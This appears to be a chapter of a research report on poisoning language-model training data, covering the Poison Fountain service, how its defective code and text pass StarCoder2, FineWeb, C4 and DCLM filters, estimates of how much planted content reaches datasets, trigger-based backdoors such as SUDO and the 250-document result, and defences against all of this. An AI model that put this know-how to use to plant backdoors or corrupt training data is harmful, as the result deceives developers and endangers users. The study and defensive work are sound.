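The people behind Poison Fountain want to damage language models, unlike the criminals behind FakeGit. Their service produces an endless supply of readable text and code with deliberate mistakes, which website owners can serve to AI companies' crawlers. When researchers ran the code through a reproduction of StarCoder2's filters, nearly all of it passed, at about the same rate as ordinary code.

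### The service and its purpose

On their website, Poison Fountain's operators say they agree with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens the human species. In response, they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", according to a statement quoted by Futurism. An unnamed insider told The Register, a technology news site, that nobody can stop a technology that has already spread worldwide, and called the service a weapon. The insider also said the project's members work for major American AI companies, but Futurism offers no independent confirmation.

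*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies both Reddit communities that argue about generative AI and the tools some of their members use against it. It dates Poison Fountain's release to December 2025, a month earlier than the press reports. In February 2026 the developer opened a forum on Reddit, and wrote more than half of the posts there whose author is known. By June the developer had announced 11 new versions of the generator. The operation appears to be small, though many people follow it.

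A participating website shows people its normal pages. When its server recognises a request from an AI crawler, it instead returns a document fetched from Poison Fountain. The service generates a new document for each request, so crawlers rarely receive the same one twice. All participating websites draw on one feed, so they get each new version of the generator automatically.

This route reaches web crawlers, but the code datasets in earlier chapters come from GitHub, so someone would have to publish the code in repositories to get it into them. Zhang and colleagues mention another tool that already packages poisoned code as repositories and uploads them to GitHub. They did not run it because that would have meant creating accounts and publishing the repositories. Their test therefore assumes that the code is already in public repositories.

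### How the researchers checked the samples

Opponents of AI disagree about whether such tools work. In 11 of 43 Reddit threads with testable claims about the tools, posters said the output would pass the filters for training data, and in 16 they expected the filters to remove it.

To find out, Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August 2026. They sorted 1,003 of them as code and 968 as text, and set aside 29 that were mixed or unreadable. Three members of the team then read a random sample of 164 code documents and 158 text documents. They called a document defective if it had at least one of four faults:

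- It named an API that does not exist. (An API is the set of functions and other interfaces that a library offers to programmers.)
- It misused a real API.
- It made a false factual claim.
- Its logic was broken.

The three readers decided each case by majority vote and rarely disagreed. Their agreement score was 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

By this standard, 109 of the 164 code documents (66.5%) were defective. Misused APIs appeared in 57.9% of the 164 and broken logic in 56.7%, so at least 48% had both. One program, for example, had two branches swapped, so it discarded a value exactly when there was one to save. Of the text documents, 69.6% were defective, and 41.8% contained an invented fact, such as a baseball team that does not exist.

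Given the sample size, the true rate for code could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 74%. A more serious weakness is that the team did not check ordinary code the same way. Readers who know that every document comes from a poisoning service may look harder for mistakes and be more likely to count unclear cases as mistakes. High agreement among the three readers would not reveal this bias, because they would all expect to find mistakes.

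The team also tried to automate the labelling with six language models, which received the same definitions and examples as the human readers. Their agreement with the human labels ranged from only 0.16 to 0.57. GPT-5.4-mini found defects in 64.6% of all the audited documents, close to the humans' 68.0%, but it often picked different documents. All six models reported broken logic and misused APIs less often than people did. They came closer to the human readers on invented facts and missing APIs, which a reader can often check without following the whole program.

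Unlike Seed-Coder's grader, these models only had to find errors. Stronger models than these six were available in August 2026 and might have done better.

### What passed the StarCoder2 rules

Zhang and colleagues reproduced StarCoder2's filters for near-duplicates, generated files, overlong lines, files with too few letters, and markup. They ran these filters on 2,000 files from The Stack, which had already been through BigCode's selection, and on 2,000 unfiltered files. The unfiltered files covered eight programming languages and came from 104 GitHub repositories with 5 to 500 stars.

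| Files | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| Poison Fountain code | 93.6% |
| Unfiltered GitHub files | 95.0% |
| The Stack | 95.3% |

The gap between Poison Fountain and the unfiltered files amounts to about 14 of the 1,003 documents, which could easily be chance. The filters did not noticeably favour the better documents either. Of the audited code that passed, 65.2% was defective, compared with 66.5% before filtering. If those proportions hold for the unaudited code, about 610 of every 1,000 code responses would be defective and still pass.

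This is to be expected, since the rules concern a file's form and these files look normal in form. 99.7% of them have valid syntax. They are also longer and more structured than typical code, with a median of 130 lines and four functions, compared with 66 lines and two functions in The Stack.

Simple checks for invented names would not have helped much. Only 3.0% of the Poison Fountain files had an import that the researchers' tool could not resolve, compared with 10.0% of files in The Stack. Among Python files that use the standard library, 3.4% referred to something that does not exist in it, about the same as the 3.8% for real code. Most of the mistakes are real functions called in the wrong way or order, which a list of valid names cannot reveal.

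This experiment probably represents near-duplicate removal less well than any other step. A real dataset builder compares each file with hundreds of millions of others, while the test sets contained a few thousand. Zhang and colleagues found that Poison Fountain's documents reuse real identifiers, licence notices and other standard text from their sources, which suggests that the generator alters existing code instead of writing all of it from scratch. If so, a large code dataset may already contain some of the originals, and near-duplicate removal would keep either the original or one lightly altered version, but not both.

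The 93.6% is therefore best read as the pass rate for per-file rules and duplicate removal within a small sample. A full pipeline's pass rate could be much lower if the generator makes small changes to well-known files, or almost the same if it changes them heavily.

The result also applies only to StarCoder2's design. Poisoned repositories with no stars could enter StarCoder2's dataset, but they would fail a star minimum like daVinci-LLM's unless somebody faked their stars. StarCoder2 has no learned grader like Seed-Coder's, and nobody seems to have tested Poison Fountain's code against one. The code has several features that Seed-Coder's prompt rewards, such as complete functions, but its broken logic could lower its score if the grader detected it.

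### How the text did against rules and classifiers

For text, the researchers reproduced the pipelines of three datasets built from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. FineWeb and the older C4 rely on rules, while DCLM adds a learned quality classifier. The results varied far more than they did for code.

| Documents | Passed FineWeb | Passed C4 | Passed DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
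| Common Crawl pages in all languages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Common Crawl pages identified as English | 33.2% | 46.8% | not reported |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Pages already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

Poison Fountain's text passes FineWeb's filters much less often than ordinary English web pages do, and C4's filters about as often. It appears to do better under both when compared with ordinary web pages in all languages, but only because most of those pages are not in English.

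Poison Fountain did poorly under FineWeb mainly because of one rule, which requires most words in a document to contain a letter. That rule caused 97.2% of the removals. Technical documentation is full of numbers and symbols, and 41 of 50 sampled Poison Fountain texts are in this style. The rule removed an even larger share of the genuine documentation, so the removals don't show that the filters detected the errors. In the audited sample, FineWeb's pipeline kept 27 texts, and 23 of them (85%) were defective. That share is higher than before filtering, but with 27 texts the increase may be due to chance.

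The learned classifiers were more favourable to the poisoned text than the rules were. When Zhang and colleagues applied DCLM's classifier directly, 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text scored above the threshold for keeping a document, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the unfiltered crawl. A classifier for FineWeb-Edu, which predicts educational value, gave the poisoned text an average score of 1.21 and FineWeb's own pages 1.14. Both results fit Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's finding that presentation affects such scores, since text laid out like a manual looks educational even when its content is wrong.

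Only 0.1% of the poisoned text survived the whole DCLM pipeline, so other steps must have removed nearly everything that the classifier would have accepted. Those steps also removed nearly everything else, including almost 99% of the pages that FineWeb's builders had selected, so the final figure is weak evidence of DCLM's ability to recognise false information. The classifier result is more informative, because a builder who relied on that score and applied fewer rules before it would have favoured Poison Fountain's text over ordinary English pages.

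Poison Fountain's text also had a lower median perplexity than FineWeb, at 31 against 42. Perplexity is a common measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, and some builders discard text with a high value. Such a filter would have been more likely to keep the poisoned text, because a false statement in fluent English is often quite predictable word by word.

### Poison sets from earlier experiments

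No one has shown that Poison Fountain harms a model, so Zhang and colleagues also tested three sets of poisoned data that had changed models' behaviour in earlier experiments. One came from TrojanPuzzle, the attack on code completion. Another contained film reviews with a hidden trigger word. The third, SUDO, contains examples that train a chat model to answer harmful requests when a trigger is present. Each poisoned document had a clean original, so the researchers could measure how much the poison itself changed a document's chance of passing the filters.

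| Poison set | Pairs | Difference under individual filters | Difference across pipelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojanPuzzle | 180 | 0.0 points | −3.3 to 0.0 points |
| Film reviews | 445 | −3.4 points | 0.0 points |
| SUDO | 2,000 | +4.6 points | −5.9 to +6.4 points |

A negative number means that fewer poisoned documents passed than clean ones. The TrojanPuzzle set has three variants with 60 pairs each, so a difference of 3.3 points within a variant is two files. The filters therefore treated the poisoned TrojanPuzzle files almost the same as the clean versions. The film reviews lost 3.4 points because a perplexity filter reacted to the rare trigger word, but none of the three text pipelines includes that filter.

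Some poison made documents more likely to pass a filter. A set of rules designed for web text accepted poisoned TrojanPuzzle files 8 to 10 points more often than clean ones, because the inserted material made short files longer. SUDO's poisoned answers also passed more often, because they replaced brief refusals with longer responses.

These comparisons don't show how many poisoned files would remain in a real dataset. Duplicate removal could still discard most of the original TrojanPuzzle files, since many were near-copies of one another. If it removed the clean versions at the same rate, the difference in removal rates would still be zero. The test shows that the poison doesn't cause files to be rejected, but it doesn't show that the attack survives.

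### What reached Common Crawl and FineWeb

AI companies don't publish what their crawlers collect, so web archives are one of the few places outsiders can look for this material. Zhang and colleagues identified eight web addresses that Reddit users had described as serving generated content. They then searched for them in Common Crawl's six monthly crawls from January to June 2026 and checked the content of the stored pages, since a site can appear in the archive without any of its poisoned pages.

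Most of what they found came from tarpits rather than Poison Fountain. Tarpits answer a crawler with an endless maze of linked pages to waste its time. Nepenthes, the best-known source in the search, fills its maze with text from a Markov chain, which picks each word according to which words followed the previous ones in some source text. The phrases look plausible, but the text as a whole makes no sense.

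| Source | What it serves | Pages captured | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | fluent code and text with errors | 14 | 14 |
| Nepenthes | Markov text | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's own tarpit | Markov text | 179 | 55 |
| Five other addresses | no generated pages in the archive | 0 | 0 |

(Common Crawl also stored 4,353 documents from two sites run by the developer of Iocaine, another tarpit. The researchers left these out of the count because no Reddit post in their data had disclosed the sites.)

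Ten of Poison Fountain's 14 documents were code and four were text. All ten code documents passed the StarCoder2 rules. This is consistent with the main result but adds little to it, since a pass rate of 93.6% would produce ten passes out of ten about half the time.

The developers of the tools run all three addresses where the search succeeded. The only independent Poison Fountain installation among the eight had no record in Common Crawl. The study therefore provides no example of an ordinary website passing Poison Fountain's output to the archive. Many such websites may exist undetected, because their owners have no reason to announce what they are doing and searching for known errors doesn't work. Every defect the researchers had confirmed by hand appeared only once in the 2,000 responses. The text that did recur was genuine material that the service had reused, so finding it elsewhere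 would not show that it came from Poison Fountain.

FineWeb can't contain anything from Poison Fountain, because the released version ends with crawls from June 2025, six months before the service appeared. It does contain at least one page from the Nepenthes maze. Common Crawl captured 53 Nepenthes pages during the period FineWeb covers, 36 of them in two crawls. The researchers scanned the more than 443 million FineWeb documents that came from those two crawls and found one Nepenthes page, with a timestamp that matched the archived capture to the second. This was about what the reproduced pipeline had predicted, since it kept 3.0% of archived Nepenthes pages.

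The case is good evidence that machine-made nonsense can pass from a website into a released training dataset. It doesn't show that wrong code can do the same. The ten code documents were in a web archive rather than in repositories, and nobody has traced any of Poison Fountain's code from GitHub into a code dataset.

The blogger's tarpit passed the filters much more often than Nepenthes, although both serve Markov text. Its archived pages passed FineWeb's pipeline 69.1% of the time and C4's 63.6%. To find the reason, the researchers rebuilt its page layout, filled it with meaningless text of their own and changed one formatting feature at a time. The share that passed FineWeb's pipeline ranged from 0% to 91.9% depending on the formatting, although the text was equally meaningless in every version. DCLM's pipeline rejected nearly all of it in every format.

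### Poison that a quality classifier rejected

An experiment in *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict these results, because a quality classifier marked every poisoned text as low quality.

The aim there was to let the owner of a dataset prove that somebody had trained a model on it. The owner chooses a secret prompt and a secret response, then adds texts to the dataset that teach a model to answer the prompt with the response, without containing either in full. A program creates these texts by repeatedly adjusting their tokens until training on them would change a model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on the secret prompt and response. This worked on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, with less than 0.005% of the training tokens poisoned and no significant drop in scores on standard tests.

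The resulting texts are mostly strings of unrelated words and fragments, because the program optimises their effect on the model without requiring them to make sense. Bouaziz and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to make the texts inconspicuous and that a builder could easily filter them out. When they ran a classifier from Nvidia's NeMo Curator tools over the data, it caught all the poisoned texts. They do not report how much ordinary text the classifier also marked as low quality, so it is unclear how much usable data such a filter would discard. They also recommend a perplexity filter, but give no figure for ordinary text to compare with the poison.

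Poison Fountain's documents read normally but contain errors in what they say or in what their code does. A classifier trained to recognise well-written text can reject a jumble of fragments without any information about the subject, but to reject a program with two branches reversed, it would have to determine what the program is for.

Even unnatural text does not always receive a low score. Iocaine serves pages that contain only titles, links and strings of words. DCLM's classifier scored 89.7% of them above its threshold when the researchers applied it directly, although earlier steps in the DCLM pipeline would have removed every one. Nvidia's success against one kind of nonsense therefore may not extend to other classifiers or other kinds of nonsense. Both results also concern prose, and a classifier for code might behave differently.

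An attacker may be able to write damaging content that also gets a good quality score. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in fine-tuning experiments, more than 90% of harmful samples optimised for a quality score survived a selection that discarded 90% of the data.

### From passing a filter to harming a model

Zhang and colleagues studied whether Poison Fountain's files would get into training data, which is only the first condition for a successful attack. They did not train a model on the files. The published poison sets don't show what such training would do, because they work differently. TrojanPuzzle's files all push a model towards the same insecure suggestion, so they reinforce each other. Poison Fountain's confirmed errors never repeated within the sample. One file may misuse a function for saving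 data and the next may reverse a comparison in a game, and the correct versions of both are probably common elsewhere in the training data.

Scattered errors might largely cancel out for this reason. Or they might teach a model something more general, such as that code often does the opposite of what its function names suggest. Fujii and colleagues improved a model's test scores considerably by rewriting its training programs, which is some indirect evidence that code quality matters. But they rewrote the whole dataset, whereas a poisoning service would supply only part of one. Other experiments found that a few hundred files were enough to plant a specific behaviour, but they don't show that so few could make a model worse at programming in general.

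Ordinary public code is also full of mistakes. No comparable audit of it exists, so nobody knows whether careful readers would find defects in 10% of normal files or in 40%. In the study of The Stack v2 that Chopra cites, roughly 3% of files had a later bug fix. That is a minimum, because it excludes bugs that nobody had found or fixed. Two thirds is very probably well above the normal rate for code that people wrote to be used, but how much harm the poisoned files could add depends on how far above it is.

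The missing baseline also affects the comparison of pass rates. Real code passed the StarCoder2 rules 95.0% of the time, but nobody knows how much of that code was correct. The filters may let through ordinary bugs and deliberate ones equally often, and models trained on such data can still write good code. Any harm from Poison Fountain would add to the effect of errors already in the training data.

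No one appears to have published a direct test of whether Poison Fountain's code makes a model write worse programs. Such a test would involve training two copies of a model, one on a normal dataset and one on the same dataset with some files replaced by Poison Fountain's code, and comparing the programs they write. Repeating this with different shares of poisoned code would show how much it takes to cause a measurable decline.

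## Estimating how much planted content reaches a training set

Zhang and colleagues tested Poison Fountain's code against one set of filters, but nobody has followed planted code through every stage from publication to a finished dataset. The closest measurement is for ordinary web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, from July 2026, estimates that a comment an attacker adds to someone else's page would end up in training data 0.13% of the time.

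### How the web estimate works

The researchers multiplied pass rates, as in the first chapter's formula. They first scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 crawl by Common Crawl and found comment systems on 3.4% of them. They then copied such pages and replaced the real comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. Text-extraction software kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Finally, they ran the pages through the filters of Dolma 3, a newer version of the Dolma corpus.

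| Stage | Pass rate | Left from 1,000,000 random pages |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Text extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% | about 24,400 |
| Heuristic filters keep the page | 28.8% | about 7,000 |
| Language filters accept it as English | 40.4% | about 2,800 |
| The quality classifier keeps it | 47.1% | about 1,340 |

The last three rates multiply to 5.5%, and all five to 0.13% (the paper's introduction gives 0.15%). When the researchers left the natural comments in place, 7.2% of the captured pages survived filtering, which they report is not significantly different from 5.5%. Even if the difference is real, an attacker would need only about 30% more pages.

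The filters evaluate each page as a whole, and 37 words rarely change whether it passes. That is probably also why the researchers saw no significant gain from having a language model revise its comments over several rounds.

The team examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no advertiser's text in any of them, because advertisements load separately from the page. That pass rate of zero rules out advertisements as a route into a training set, whatever the pass rates at other steps.

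The 0.13% estimate doesn't account for spam filters, moderators or the wait for the crawler to return, because the researchers posted nothing on live websites to avoid harming anyone. It also counts every page with a comment system as open to the attacker. In a separate count by the same team, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments (23%) let people post without an account. If an attacker could use only those pages, the inclusion probability would fall to about 0.03%.

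### The 250-document result

An inclusion probability is hard to interpret without a rough idea of how many documents an attacker needs. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each contained a passage of normal text, a trigger phrase and a long run of random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

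The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. Earlier researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

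Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they taught a model to switch from English to German and when they fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests after a trigger. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) report it for a model that screens conversations for dangerous content.

In the main experiment, the model learned to print nonsense after a rare phrase, which is close to harmless. It annoys users, but they can see at once that something is wrong. Anthropic, which took part in the study, chose this behaviour partly because researchers can measure it during training. The company says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or for backdoors in code, which earlier work had found harder to plant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the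 result doesn't prove 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex policy for stealing data.

### Putting the two numbers together

Dividing the number of documents by the inclusion probability gives the number of pages an attacker would have to try:

250 / 0.0013 ≈ 192,000

This is within the range of 100,000 to 1 million that *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* gives. Most of those pages would have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,500 comments. If the attacker could use only forms that need no account, they would need roughly 850,000 pages to post the same number of comments.

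The division is correct, but it combines figures from two studies that used different poison. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' study contained about 420,000 tokens in total. At 37.5 words each, 250 comments would contain perhaps 12,500 tokens. Nobody has shown that so little text can implant even the gibberish backdoor.

Gibberish is also the kind of poison most easily lost before training. Some dataset builders first have a language model rephrase web pages. When the researchers who made the comment estimate tried this, the garbled answers survived in 1.2% of documents, while claims that one company's products were better than another's survived in 65.3%. The known threshold therefore applies to the kind of poison that rephrasing mostly removes, and there is no comparable threshold for the product claims.

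The same researchers did train models on such claims, with up to 1.3 billion parameters. At the lowest dose, the claims made up 0.001% of the training tokens, or about half a million tokens for the largest model. That model then preferred the favoured company in 63.7% of test questions, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Further training on ordinary conversations removed most of the effect, bringing the figures to 53.6% and 51.3%, and hardly more remained with a dose 100 times as large. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic training of this kind.

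### Why the web rates don't carry over to code

Filters mostly assess the page a comment appears on, which may be years old, so a planted comment can pass with it. A planted repository has to pass on its own, including any minimum for stars or links between files. The closest equivalent of a planted comment would be a change to somebody else's project, made through an accepted pull request or a hijacked account.

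Duplicate removal had no effect on the comments because each was part of a different page. For code, it is one of the stages that remove the most content, especially when an attacker publishes copies.

Common Crawl visits the web about once a month, so a planted comment has several chances to be captured, whereas The Stack v3 took a single snapshot. Thousands of website owners moderate their comments separately, but GitHub alone moderates all the planted repositories. An attacker on GitHub could therefore do much better or much worse than the average.

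Some differences between code and web datasets help the attacker. Code datasets don't use the English filter that removed about 60% of the remaining pages in the web estimate, and StarCoder2's file rules are far more lenient than the web heuristics.

### What the same estimate would need for repositories

Papers on code backdoors tend not to estimate how much planted content reaches a training set. *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (2026), for example, proposes using stars and forks to raise the "inclusion probability" and then assumes that some of the poisoned samples get in. The table lists the information needed to replace that assumption with an estimate.

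| Stage | Status | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The repository stays online until the crawl | unknown for harmless-looking code | deletion rates for repositories with fake stars, many of which held malware |
| The crawler finds and downloads it | measurable from public archives | GH Archive and the repository list of The Stack v3 |
| The builder selects the repository | measurable for open pipelines, unknown for closed ones | published rules, and star counts from the time of the crawl |
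| Duplicate removal keeps the file | measurable for known sybil repositories, unknown for newly written ones | group labels in The Stack v3 |
| File rules keep the file | measured for one source of wrong code | 93.6% for Poison Fountain under StarCoder2's rules |
| A quality classifier keeps the file | unknown | no published test on planted code |
| The file remains in later releases | measurable from public archives | release notes and successive versions |
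| Enough files remain to change the model | unknown for pretraining on code | 160 files in fine-tuning experiments, 250 documents for gibberish |

Researchers could close several of these gaps without publishing any poisoned files. Hugging Face released the full corpus behind The Stack v3 as well as the training set. The full version records each repository's stars, forks and creation date, keeps all the near-duplicates, and labels each group of them. It also lists 28.3 billion files whose contents it left out. A researcher with a list of sybil repositories could look up which ones the crawler collected, which of their files were grouped with near-duplicates, and which file from each group went into the training set.

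*Fresh Data for Coding Models* reports that 173 million of 224 million repositories (77%) contributed at least some content to the training set, but only 15.9 of 113.7 terabytes (14%) remained. These figures are for ordinary code, and a planted repository might do better or worse than either.

The lists that Orchid and Island published are a starting point for an estimate, at least for repositories old enough to be in the crawl. *MalTotal* (2026) shows that researchers can find more, but that this takes a lot of checking. Its scanner flagged 1,553 of 2,168 repositories sampled from a larger collection, and manual review confirmed 564 as malicious.

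A list of repositories that are still online would overstate the survival rate because it omits the ones GitHub has removed. GH Archive avoids this problem because its log keeps the names of deleted repositories. Nobody seems to have published the comparison. In related work, *Cracks in The Stack* (2025) used the research archive World of Code to identify potentially vulnerable, buggy or little-used files in The Stack v2.

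Deleting a repository can also remove its code from a dataset after the crawl, though sometimes only after a model has trained on it. Version 2.1.0 of BigCode's *The Stack v2* dropped repositories that had become private or unreachable, but StarCoder2 had trained on the previous version.

The first rate is the hardest to obtain. Most known sybil repositories carry malware, so their deletion rates are a poor guide to how often GitHub deletes harmless-looking code. Measuring how long such code stays online would mean either publishing it or getting the figures from GitHub.

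### Two hypothetical scenarios

The following scenarios use invented rates to find out which unknown matters most. Neither is a forecast.

In both cases, an attacker publishes 10,000 repositories with one poisoned file each. The builder selects half of the repositories that are still online, and the file rules keep 90% of the files in those. The share still online is 10% in one case, close to what He and colleagues found for repositories with fake-star campaigns, and 95% in the other, close to what they found for random repositories.

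In the first scenario, the repositories are identical clones, so duplicate removal leaves at most one poisoned file. In the second, they are distinct fabricated projects, and duplicate removal keeps 80% of the poisoned files.

| | 10% still online | 95% still online |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories online | 1,000 | 9,500 |
| Repositories selected | 500 | 4,750 |
| **Identical clones:** files in the dataset | at most 1 | at most 1 |
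| **Distinct projects:** files after duplicate removal | 400 | 3,800 |
| **Distinct projects:** files in the dataset | 360 | 3,420 |

GitHub's removals change the second result by a factor of 9.5 but don't affect the first. Switching from clones to distinct projects changes the result by a factor of at least 360. The share of planted files that survives duplicate removal therefore has the largest effect on the estimate, and it depends on how similar those files are to one another.

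Real campaigns would probably fall between the two. If a program produced all 10,000 projects from 50 templates, and duplicate removal recognised each group of copies, at most 50 poisoned files would remain, however many repositories the attacker added. It is then more useful to count distinct groups, which a researcher could do for FakeGit's repositories with standard deduplication software. No published figure exists for projects that a language model writes one by one.

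A star minimum could reduce either result to zero if the repositories had no stars. In an open pipeline, anyone can read the rule and estimate what enough fake stars would cost. In a closed pipeline the rule is unknown, and it could affect the estimate more than everything else in the table.

The less favourable case for distinct projects yields 360 files, which is more than 250, but the attack might still fail. The 250 documents all trained the model in one crude behaviour, and nobody knows how many files it takes to plant an insecure habit in a large code model during pretraining.

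## What dataset curators and platforms can do

Nobody knows how many poisoned files it takes to cause harm, so dataset builders have no safe number to aim for. They can still reduce the share of planted files that gets through each stage, and GitHub can act before the files are crawled. Researchers have proposed or tested defences for most stages, but have rarely tested them on anything close to a full training corpus.

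### Making fake stars less useful

GitHub counts every star equally. Hao He and colleagues suggest giving more weight to stars from active accounts, or from developers who use the project in their own software. This would work best against the cheapest fake stars. About 32% of the accounts in fake star campaigns had starred a single repository and done almost nothing else, so their stars could count for very little.

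The other accounts would be harder to discount. They stay active for about as long as ordinary accounts, so age is a poor measure of an account's standing, and some of them also publish code. Sellers could make their accounts more realistic, as sellers of fake Facebook Likes have done to evade similar detectors, but that would at least raise the price of a fake star. Weighting stars by account standing would also make honest newcomers' stars count for less.

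Hao He and colleagues also suggest that GitHub quietly ignore stars from suspicious accounts, and say that StarScout is ready for this use. An honest project would lose a few stars if GitHub made a mistake, so GitHub would need less certainty than it needs to delete a repository. Outsiders would find this harder, because they can't see evidence such as IP addresses and GitHub no longer shows them who starred a project. Dataset builders would benefit only if they used stars and GitHub published the adjusted counts.

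Fake stars could also help GitHub find malware. GitHub sometimes removes a malicious repository's stars but leaves the repository online, and He and colleagues suspect that it removes fake accounts and malware separately. They reported 130 malicious repositories to GitHub, and all were gone by August 2025. But a malware search would probably miss a working program with one insecure setting.

The security company Socket already uses the detector to alert customers whose software depends on a package with suspicious stars. Hao He (2024), who led the research as an intern there, announced the alert and warned that the detection methods produce false positives. Socket later raised alerts for 283 of two million inventories of the components in its customers' products, or about one in 7,000. The rate is low partly because few repositories with fake star campaigns are also published as packages.

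An alert justifies reviewing a package but does not prove that it is malicious. In the 2024 data, only three of the repositories behind 88 flagged packages had disappeared from GitHub, compared with about 89% of all campaign repositories. A dataset builder could check its list of repositories against the same detections with little effort.

### Evidence that takes longer to build

Dataset builders could also look for signs of quality that take more work to fake, such as the number of other projects that depend on a repository's code. Hao He and colleagues found that 77.5% of the packages linked to fake star campaigns had no known open-source repository that depended on them. They give no figure for ordinary packages, many of which probably have no dependents either. An attacker could also publish packages that depend on one another, so builders would have to discount dependents that have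 no links to the rest of GitHub.

A long record of code review is also hard to invent. Repositories with fake star campaigns had few issues, pull requests or comments, which He and colleagues consider much harder to fake than stars. Language models may be making them easier to fake, because they can write a plausible discussion between accounts that one person controls.

Contributors with a record in unrelated projects are another good sign that a repository is genuine, but FakeGit's copies also show this sign because they include the original programmers' commits. To exclude the copies, a dataset builder would have to credit each commit only to the repository where it first appeared.

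Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend that developers record where each piece of data came from, when they collected it and how they filtered it. Such records help developers find and remove poisoned data later, though they don't keep it out. They could also settle disputes about past attacks. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public GitHub repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and that this text let users bypass the model's safeguards. Without DeepSeek's records, outsiders cannot easily tell whether R1 learned the text in training or came across it another way, such as through a web search.

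### Caps and waiting periods

A cap on how much one source can contribute would have to cover clusters of accounts that appear to belong together, for example because they publish similar READMEs or update them at the same time. A cap per repository or per account would barely affect an operation like FakeGit, which spreads its repositories over thousands of accounts.

Suppose a dataset builder accepts at most 100 files from each cluster. An attacker with 10,000 files in one recognised cluster would get 100 into the dataset. If the attacker split the files among 50 groups that the builder couldn't connect, up to 5,000 would get in. The cap could also exclude honest users' files if the builder mistakenly grouped them into one cluster, since students on the same course may publish similar projects in the same week.

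If dataset builders waited before using newly published repositories, GitHub would have time to remove malware. In the 2024 data, 7.86% of the deleted campaign repositories had lasted more than a month, and about 11% of all campaign repositories were still online. A builder who waited a month and dropped any that had been deleted would therefore have kept roughly 18% of the campaign repositories. Waiting has little downside beyond the loss of the newest code, but it removes only the malware that somebody notices.

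Attackers can also publish early and wait, or add bad code to an old repository. Builders should therefore apply the delay to each version of a file and count from the day a crawler or archive first recorded that version, not from its commit date.

Hijacked accounts defeat most of these checks, because the reputation they exploit is real.

| Defence | What happens if the attacker hijacks an established account |
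|---|---|
| Stars weighted by account | fails, because the account's stars carry full weight and its projects keep their own |
| Dependents, review history and known contributors | fails, because all of them are genuine |
| Minimum age for a repository | fails, because the repository is old |
| Delay for each new version of a file | works if somebody notices the change in time |
| Cap per account or cluster | still limits the amount, so the attacker needs more accounts |
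| Checks on the files themselves | work as well as before |

The delay might have to be long, since FakeGit's operators were still using some hijacked accounts months after apparently taking them over.

### Scanning files for known weaknesses

Antivirus scans like BigCode's take little compute but miss insecure code. Static analysis is better suited to finding it because it searches a program for known weaknesses without running it. A simple rule could find ECB, an insecure encryption mode, by name.

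Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, tested the static analysis tool Semgrep on 1,200 short Python samples. The poisoned samples had no trigger. Each was an insecure version of a secure program that did the same job and had the same description.

| Poisoned samples out of 1,200 | Poisoned samples caught | Poisoned samples missed | Clean samples flagged |
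|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to catch | none to miss | 91 |
| 60 | 35 | 25 | 80 |
| 120 | 73 | 47 | 62 |
| 240 | 149 | 91 | 38 |

Semgrep caught about 60% of the poisoned samples. False alarms (last column) fell as poisoned versions replaced secure ones, which implies that Semgrep had flagged 53 of the 240 replaced samples (22%) while they were still secure. A builder who dropped every flagged file would therefore lose many correct examples of security-sensitive code, which a model needs to learn secure coding.

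Improta also tried two methods that train a model on the data and then look for samples that the model represents unusually. Both did worse than Semgrep. At the highest poisoning rate, they scored at most 0.40, compared with Semgrep's 0.70, on a measure that combines missed poison and false alarms (a perfect detector would score 1).

An attacker can run the same public scanner before publishing. Some poisoning attacks also place the insecure code in comments or documentation, which static analysis normally doesn't cover.

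### Two detectors built for poisoned code

*Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models* (Ghannoum and Ghafari, 2025) describes CodeGarrison, a classifier that detects poisoned Java code. Three existing models convert each sample into numbers that represent its structure and vocabulary, and CodeGarrison learns which patterns of numbers indicate poison. The researchers developed it on 250,000 samples, half of them poisoned, and it was 90.3% to 95.5% accurate on four attacks. In one breakdown of the results, it flagged 751 of 20,000 clean samples (3.8%) and missed 1,665 of 20,000 poisoned ones (8.3%).

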